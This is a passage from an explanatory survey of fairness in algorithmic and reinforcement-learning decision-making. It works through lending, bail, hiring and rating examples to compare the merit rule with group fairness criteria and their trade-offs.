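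The alternative is to replace the missing outcomes of refused applicants with predictions, but errors in these predictions can hide unfairness. In the original example, with 100 applicants in each group, 10 of the 50 people the lender refuses in group B would have repaid. If the lender's model predicts that only five would have, B's true positive rate appears to be 36/41, or 88%, instead of 78%. The measured gap with group A shrinks from 16 percentage points to 6, even though no applicant is better off.

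Valdrighi and colleagues derive how large this distortion is for accuracy parity, which requires decisions to be correct equally often in each group. The difference between the true gap and the estimated one depends on the share of people refused in each group and the average prediction error among them. If the estimated gap and the distortion are each below half of some limit, the true gap is guaranteed to be below that limit.

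The lender cannot directly measure its errors on refused applicants. It can estimate them from the people it accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the ones it now refuses. This works only if the lender has sometimes accepted such people. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, SELLF, that penalises a policy if the people it accepts become too different from the people it refuses. In effect, the lender gives up some profit to keep learning about applicants it would otherwise refuse.

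In the lending simulation, scores ran from 1 to 10 and moved by one point after a repayment or a default. The lender started with resources of 1,000, earned 0.2 on each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default. The target was a gap in true positive rates between groups of at most 0.05.

| Algorithm | Gap in true positive rates | Final resources |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
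| POCAR, a fairness algorithm that checks accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR with access to everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

Without the missing outcomes, POCAR was barely fairer than an algorithm that ignored fairness. SELLF met the fairness target and ended with more money than the version of POCAR that had all the outcomes, because SELLF accepted more applicants. But including the starting stock of 1,000 in the totals understates the cost of fairness. SELLF earned 246 and the profit-maximiser earned 625, so SELLF gave up about three fifths of the profit.

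The other two tests had more mixed results. In a simulation of bail decisions based on the COMPAS data, SELLF reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05 and ended with 991, compared with 999 for the profit-maximiser. In a simulation of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation course, the target was for the same share of students in each group to be able to pass the exam. SELLF lowered the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12, because the students' starting points affected these shares much more than who got a place.

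The loans that reveal the missing outcomes go to riskier applicants, many of whom will default and have their credit scores fall. A lender could therefore use SELLF to measure equal opportunity accurately and still cause the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues describe.

### Fairness now against fairness later

Valdrighi and colleagues, drawing partly on Lear and Zhang (2025), explain that a policy affects the gap between groups directly through each year's decisions and indirectly through the circumstances that earlier decisions created. The lender's original rule treats applicants with equal scores the same, so its 30-point gap in selection rates comes entirely from the difference in scores between the groups. Demographic parity leaves that difference in place and offsets it with a direct preference for B, accepting low scorers from B but not from A.

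With 900 applicants in A and 100 in B, either fairness constraint makes the gap between the groups' mean scores grow faster. In one round, the gap widens by 14.1 points without a constraint, 27.3 under demographic parity and 30.1 under equal opportunity. The lender will then probably need to favor B even more strongly to achieve parity in the next round, which will cost it more and lead to more defaults in B.

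Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of two groups whose members became more or less qualified in response to the lender's decisions. They compared algorithms that planned ahead with ones that considered only the current step, including some that gave half the weight to demographic parity. In a population based on US census data, the short-sighted algorithms widened the gap between the groups' qualification rates, and one that aimed for parity increasingly violated it over time. The algorithms that planned ahead raised qualification rates in both groups, which eventually made it easier to be both fair and accurate.

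The algorithms had to accept worse results at first to achieve this. In one simulated population, accepting many people brought an immediate reward but weakened the incentive to become qualified. The short-sighted algorithm accepted them anyway, while L-UCBFair was stricter early on and did better over the 100 steps of each episode. Yin and colleagues also trained an algorithm called R-TD3, which gives fairness very little weight at the first step and full weight at the last. Compared with the same method without a fairness term, it reduced the total gap between groups over 150 steps but lost more accuracy.

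An algorithm that plans ahead can also aim for equal qualification rates across groups, which no single round of decisions can change. This goal is closer to what many supporters of group criteria want, because it removes the cause of unequal selection instead of compensating for it. In the simulations, both algorithms that planned ahead achieved equal qualification rates.

The people harmed early on are often not the ones who benefit later. Someone turned away in the first year by a deliberately strict policy gains nothing from the higher qualification rates of later applicants. Yin and colleagues concede that such losses may be hard to justify to those affected, especially when the guarantees rest on assumptions that may not hold. They also note that nobody can truly validate the approach without trying it on a real population, which raises further ethical problems.

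## The same decisions judged by both kinds of fairness

Joseph and colleagues wrote the merit rule for choosing one option from several, but a lender can accept as many applicants as it likes. The rule carries over if it is applied to applicants' chances of getting a loan. One applicant may then have a better chance than another only if the lender expects to earn more from lending to the first.

In the running example, expected profit depends only on the score. The merit rule therefore requires that two applicants with the same score have the same chance of acceptance, whichever group they are in, and that a higher score never lowers that chance. If h, m and l are the probabilities of accepting a high, medium and low scorer, this means h ≥ m ≥ l, with the same three numbers for both groups.

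The lender's original rule passes because it has h = m = 1 and l = 0, but the rules that satisfy a group criterion at the lowest cost fail. All the rules below accept every high scorer and no low scorers, so they differ only in how they treat medium scorers.

| Rule | A's medium scorers accepted | B's medium scorers accepted | Merit rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
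| Single threshold | 100% | 100% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Cheapest for demographic parity | 0% | 100% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Cheapest for equal opportunity | 41% | 100% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Cheapest for equalized odds | 21% | 86% | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The last three rules all break the merit rule because A's medium scorers have a worse chance of a loan than B's, although 60% of each would repay.

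### Only a lottery passes both

No cleverer choice of h, m and l gets around this. Demographic parity requires the two groups' selection rates to match:

0.5h + 0.3m + 0.2l = 0.2h + 0.3m + 0.5l

The medium terms cancel, which leaves h = l. Since m lies between h and l, all three probabilities are equal, so everybody has the same chance of a loan.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rates to match. Group A has 45 repayers with high scores, 18 with medium scores and 4 with low scores, and group B has 18, 18 and 10:

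(45h + 18m + 4l)/67 = (18h + 18m + 10l)/46

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 864h = 378m + 486l. Because 378 and 486 add up to 864, h is a weighted average of m and l. Neither m nor l can be larger than h, so their average equals h only if both equal h. The result is again a lottery with the same odds for everyone. Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so it also results in this lottery.

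The most profitable such lottery accepts all 200 applicants, and profit falls from 68 to 26. If a default cost the lender 3 instead of 1, accepting everyone would lose 148, and the most profitable lottery would refuse everyone.

The proof works because group A has a larger share of its members, and of its repayers, above every cutoff than group B does. Any rule that rewards a higher score therefore favours A on average. In a population without this pattern, the two kinds of fairness can coexist. Suppose half of A had medium scores and half low, while 45% of B had high scores and 55% low. The lender could accept every high scorer, 90% of medium scorers and no low scorers, which would select 45% of each group and satisfy the merit rule. Its profit would be 45 instead of 46. Equal opportunity would still force a lottery, because medium scorers would need a better chance of acceptance than high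 scorers.

A regulator might settle for a smaller gap instead of none. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies this kind of trade-off through the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. It connects the frontier to discrimination lawsuits, in which a court may ask whether the decision-maker could have met its goal with less inequality. In the lending example, the answer depends heavily on whether the lender must also follow the merit rule:

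| Largest gap allowed in selection rates | Best profit | Best profit under the merit rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 68 | 68 |
| 20 points | 66 | 54 |
| 10 points | 64 | 40 |
| None | 62 | 26 |

Without the merit rule, the lender narrows the gap by one point each time it turns away a medium scorer from A, at a cost of 0.2. With the merit rule, it has to raise all low scorers' chances together, and each point costs 1.4, seven times as much. Under the four-fifths ratio, the best profit would be 50.7 instead of 64.5. The lender would make about 29 loans to low scorers, and four in five of those would fail.

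### A lasting cost and a temporary one

The lender in these tables already knows how likely each applicant is to repay. Demographic parity still lowers its profit by 6 for every 200 applicants, and equal opportunity lowers it by 3.5. More data of the same kind would not reduce these losses, because they come from the difference between the groups and not from any mistake by the lender. A group criterion leaves profit unchanged only when the most profitable rule already satisfies it.

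The merit rule does not reduce this lender's reward. Like the long-term version from Jabbari and colleagues, it reduces reward only while an institution is still learning which options are better.

In the earlier bandit example, FairBandits received about 300 fewer repayments than UCB before it settled on high scorers, which is a loss of about 600 in profit if a repayment earns 1 and a default loses 1. Demographic parity would cost the lender the same amount after 20,000 applicants, and the loss would keep growing after that. The 20,000 figure is only a rough guide because the two settings differ, with FairBandits making one loan at a time.

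"Temporary" can also mean a very long time, since exact fairness in an MDP may take exponentially many steps to learn, and a firm could close before then. If repayment rates drift with the economy, the lender has to keep relearning them and paying to do so.

### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor checking a group criterion needs group labels and decisions. Checking equal opportunity also requires the outcomes of refused applicants, which are missing. The merit rule doesn't require group labels, but it requires two things that are harder to get.

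The records don't show the probability behind each decision. If the lender accepted one applicant with a medium score and refused another, it may have drawn lots fairly or favoured a friend, and the records would be the same either way. To tell which, the auditor would have to read the algorithm or run it many times.

The other is the true expected reward. To confirm with the usual 95% confidence that medium scorers in A and B repay at the same rate, to within five percentage points either way, the auditor would need about 740 loans to medium scorers in each group, and the example has 30. For the long-term rule, even a complete loan book would not be enough, because Q* is the value when all later decisions are optimal, and the firm may never make those decisions. In practice, the auditor would have to rely on a proof that the algorithm complies, and on that proof's assumptions.

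*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) suggests treating a person's features only as noisy signals of merit and asking experts in the field what those signals reveal. This makes the disagreement visible, but an auditor who suspects that the experts' estimates are less accurate for one group will still need the group labels.

### Whom each definition protects

The merit rule protects a person from losing out to someone less promising. Joseph and colleagues point out that a less creditworthy population may get fewer loans overall under their rule. But on any day when one of its members is at least as creditworthy as an applicant from another population, the lender must not favour the other applicant. In the lending example, the rule protects A's medium scorers, who lose out under all three group criteria.

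Group criteria guarantee nothing to any individual, and they do not always help the group either. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues warn that popular fairness constraints often harm marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. Equalized odds makes both groups of the lender's applicants worse off, cutting A's loans from 80 to about 56 and B's from 50 to about 46.

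Neither approach helps much with the ten low scorers in group B who would have repaid. The merit rule lets the lender refuse them because the lender can't tell them apart from the 40 who would default. Equal opportunity counts them, since refusing them lowers B's true positive rate, but the lender can comply most cheaply without giving any of them a loan.

### Whose interests count as merit

The main objection to the merit rule is that it defines merit as usefulness to the institution. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal. It predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to look after elderly relatives, so both may be less available outside regular hours. An economist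 testifies that the system is not discriminatory because it maximises profits.

The merit rule would support the economist. It would even forbid the company from giving Lakisha and Jamal a better chance than colleagues with higher predicted profits. In Kasy's second case, a university admits students from underrepresented minorities at lower predicted grades, and an auditor calls this biased. The merit rule would support the auditor too, if predicted grades are the reward. Kasy calls it an "ideological sleight of hand" to replace the interests of disadvantaged groups with those of owners.

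Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, from what the person affected cares about, such as income. They show that an employer who predicts productivity perfectly and maximises profit automatically satisfies predictive parity. The criticism that an employer can meet a fairness criterion just by maximising profit applies even more strongly to the merit rule, which a profit-maximising employer can satisfy even with imperfect predictions, as long as it breaks ties by lottery. It applies least to demographic parity, which makes no reference to merit.

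Kasy would instead judge a decision by its effect on people's lives, with more weight on those who are worse off. How much this changes the decision depends on how much the institution's interests differ from those of the people it judges. In the lending example, using the earlier credit score figures, a loan raises a medium scorer's score on average and lowers a low scorer's. Someone who cared only about group B's credit scores would therefore make the same loans to B as the profit-maximising lender. In the promotion case, the company might gain very little by choosing a colleague over Jamal, while Jamal loses a lot.

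So the objection is convincing where interests diverge, but it doesn't show that rewards are always the wrong thing to compare. An employer could include effects on workers in its reward, and the merit rule would then protect whoever benefits most. This is why Kasy and Abebe think it matters who chooses the objective. Their alternative also requires someone to estimate how each decision affects people's welfare and decide how much weight to give each person.

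### Prejudiced customers

An employer that wants only good work may still have a biased measure of it. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study that found evidence of customers discriminating by race and gender at an American restaurant chain. Customer ratings increasingly affect workers' hours, roles and pay.

On one online platform, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned when customers rated workers out of five stars, according to ScienceBlog's *Star Ratings Cost Non-White Workers 9¢ on the Dollar*. The platform then switched to thumbs up or down without announcing it, and the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared, according to the researchers' own account, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. The new scale is unlikely to have made anyone better at the job, so the earlier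 gap probably came from the customers.

Suppose a platform has 100 workers in each of two groups, A and B, and 60 in each group do good work. Customers give good ratings to all 60 in A but to only 40 of the 60 in B. The platform predicts ratings perfectly and keeps everyone who will get a good one, so it keeps 60 workers from A and 40 from B.

If a good rating counts as the reward, this satisfies the merit rule. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because the platform keeps every worker with a good rating in both groups. But the platform keeps all the workers in A whose work is actually good and only two thirds of those in B. Equal opportunity misses this disparity, as the merit rule does, because the labels that define who is qualified reflect the prejudice. Demographic parity does not use the labels, and it is violated because the platform keeps 60% of A's workers and 40% of B's.

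Detecting the problem is easier than correcting it. To reach parity, the platform could keep 20 more workers from B, but only 20 of the remaining 60 are good. If it picks at random, it gets about seven good workers and 13 poor ones. The customers' prejudice doesn't affect the parity criterion, but the platform still relies on their ratings to choose within group B.

The correction works much better if prejudice lowers every rating in group B without changing the order. The platform could then keep the 60 highest-rated workers from each group and would have the right ones. This is the relative-rank approach of Grazzi and colleagues, who note that it makes the same choices as maximising reward when both groups have the same distribution of rewards. Here the distributions of actual work match, even though the ratings do not, but somebody has to assume that they match. If one group really did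 worse work, demographic parity and relative rank would ignore that difference too.

The problem is harder if prejudiced customers also take their business elsewhere instead of only leaving bad ratings. The employer then has no measurement error to fix with a new rating scale, because a worker from group B really does bring in less money. The merit rule allows the employer to pass that worker over, just as the long-term rule allowed a firm to give in to hostile staff.

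### What each definition assumes people deserve

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, trace such disagreements to different assumptions about what people deserve. They start from equality of opportunity, an idea from political philosophy under which people's outcomes may differ because of things for which they are morally accountable, but not because of circumstances such as race or the family they were born into.

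The framework assigns each person a deserved benefit, *d*, based on what they are accountable for, and an actual benefit, *a*. The difference, *u* = *a* − *d*, is the advantage or disadvantage that comes from the algorithm's errors. In the version based on Rawls, people with the same *d* must have the same distribution of *u*, whatever their circumstances.

A loan counts as a benefit of 1 and a refusal as 0. If repayers deserve a loan and defaulters do not, then *d* = Y. A refused repayer has *u* = −1, and a defaulter who gets a loan has *u* = +1. Under the lender's original rule, 6% of A's repayers and 22% of B's have *u* = −1, while 52% of A's defaulters and 26% of B's have *u* = +1. Equalized odds requires both shares to match across the groups, while equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the repayers' shares to match.

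If everybody deserves a loan equally, then *d* = 1 for all applicants. Everyone the lender refuses, 20% of A and 50% of B, has *u* = −1. Requiring these shares to match gives demographic parity.

Predictive parity requires a different version of equality of opportunity, in which people are equally deserving if they rank equally within their own group. Heidari and colleagues give an example using years of education. Alice and Bob both have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version requires the same job prospects for Alice and Bob. The relative version requires the same prospects for Alice and Ben, who each have the most education among applicants of their sex. Hiring by relative rank applies the same idea.

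| Definition | What determines what a person deserves |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing, since everyone deserves the same |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | The recorded outcome |
| Predictive parity | The prediction |
| Merit rule | Expected reward to the institution |

The last row extends the framework, which covers only group criteria. The framework's closest match to the merit rule is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", in which employers judge everyone by the attributes that serve the employer's legitimate goals. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) objects that formal equality applies only at the moment of decision, so it can't account for the inequalities surrounding that decision.

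The merit rule is harsher than formal equality in one respect, because it lets an institution use sensitive features such as race if they help to predict reward. Heidari and colleagues equate formal equality with removing those features from the data. In the profiling example from Hardt and colleagues, two applicants had the same average financial record, but their groups alone gave one an 88% chance of repaying and the other 12%. The merit rule would allow the lender to accept the first and refuse the second.

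Treating repayment as desert seems reasonable for most loans, but not when a borrower defaults because their employer has closed. Heidari and colleagues mention drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they took because luck decides which few of them crash. By the same reasoning, a lender should judge borrowers by their risk rather than by what happened to them. But drivers choose to drink, while a borrower's risk may depend on their parents' savings. None of the rows in the table fits a loan perfectly, and equal desert fits worst when a loan is likely to harm the person who gets it.

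The framework also makes the clash between equalized odds and predictive parity less troubling. The two criteria assume incompatible views of what people deserve, and Heidari and colleagues think that usually at most one is acceptable in a given setting, so nobody needs to satisfy both. The merit rule and equal opportunity conflict for a similar reason. Under equal opportunity, B's ten low-scoring repayers deserved loans because they would have repaid, while the merit rule bases what they deserved on their 20% chance of repaying.

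### Methods that combine both kinds

One compromise is to apply the merit rule only within each group. The lender may then never prefer a worse applicant to a better one from the same group, while a group criterion governs the balance between groups. All three adjusted rules in the lending example already satisfy this, so they need no further change. However, because a lottery satisfies the merit rule, the lender could choose carefully in one group and by lottery in the other. The policy of Grazzi and colleagues avoids this by selecting on rank in every group. The lender still favors B's medium scorers over A's, so the compromise gives up the full merit rule's protection across groups.

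Cimpean and colleagues let the people responsible choose the balance, using FAReL to compare policies that no other policy beats on every measure. For the lender, these policies would look like the middle column of the earlier table of profits and gaps. FAReL's individual measures compare how similar people are treated, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, and do not include the merit rule.

In the hiring simulation, an algorithm built a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. When it optimised only for performance, it already treated men and women almost equally by every group measure, but it did worse on individual fairness. Adding one group measure and one individual measure to its goals kept group fairness high with a small loss of performance. This was a fairly easy case, because applicants' features predicted well whether the company should hire them.

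Fraud detection was harder than hiring. The algorithm chose which card transactions to check on two continents with different fraud rates, and policies with almost the same performance differed widely in equal opportunity and predictive parity. This is unsurprising given the theorems about unequal base rates. Measured individual fairness also depended heavily on the choice of similarity formula, which mattered much less in hiring.

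Cimpean and colleagues also tested biased rewards by adding 0.1 to the reward for hiring any man, or only Belgian men. Policies trained for performance, demographic parity and individual fairness still treated men and women about equally. Neither fairness measure uses the reward, so they could counteract its bias. But the bias was small compared with the score for an applicant's quality, which ran from −1 to 1, and a stronger bias might have been harder to offset.

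Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, combine a group criterion at every step with a goal for the population. They call the first short-term fairness. Long-term fairness, in their sense, means that the groups end up with the same distribution of features, such as credit scores. Their algorithm, F-PPO, pursues the two in different ways:

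1. After the policy proposes a decision, the algorithm checks whether the opposite decision would reduce the gap between groups over recent decisions. If so, and if the policy was not too sure of its choice, the algorithm reverses it.
2. During training, it measures the earthmover distance between the groups' features. It rewards actions that shrink the distance while the short-term gap is small, and penalises actions that widen it while the short-term gap is large.

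The first step breaks the merit rule, because two applicants with the same score can get different answers depending on who came before them. Hu and colleagues present the limit as a way to confine reversals to doubtful cases, but in their loan simulation it loosens as training goes on. With their settings, by iteration 350 the algorithm may reverse any decision to which the policy assigns a probability below about 99.7%.

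The simulated bank made similar profits with F-PPO and three alternatives. The standard algorithm, which ignored fairness, had by far the largest gap in true positive rates, while the other three methods kept it below 0.1. F-PPO also had the smallest gap between the groups' credit scores, and that gap kept shrinking. The credit score gap grew with an earlier method that simply added equal opportunity to the long-term objective.

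Closing the gap in credit scores removes the conflict between the two kinds of fairness. Like Dwork and colleagues, Hu and colleagues use the earthmover distance between groups to bound the gap in selection rates. The gap is at most that distance multiplied by how fast the chance of acceptance can change with the features. If each extra point of credit score changes that chance by at most 0.1, and the groups are half a point apart, their selection rates differ by at most five percentage points. For a sharp cutoff, where one point can take someone from certain refusal to certain acceptance, the bound is 50 percentage points, which is much less useful.

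When the distance between the groups is zero, even a sharp cutoff accepts both at the same rate. If both of the lender's groups had 35 high scorers, 30 medium scorers and 35 low scorers, the original single threshold would satisfy the merit rule and all three group criteria, and profit would still be 68. However, the distance also shrinks when the better-off group's scores fall, so anyone using it as a target should check which group's scores have changed.
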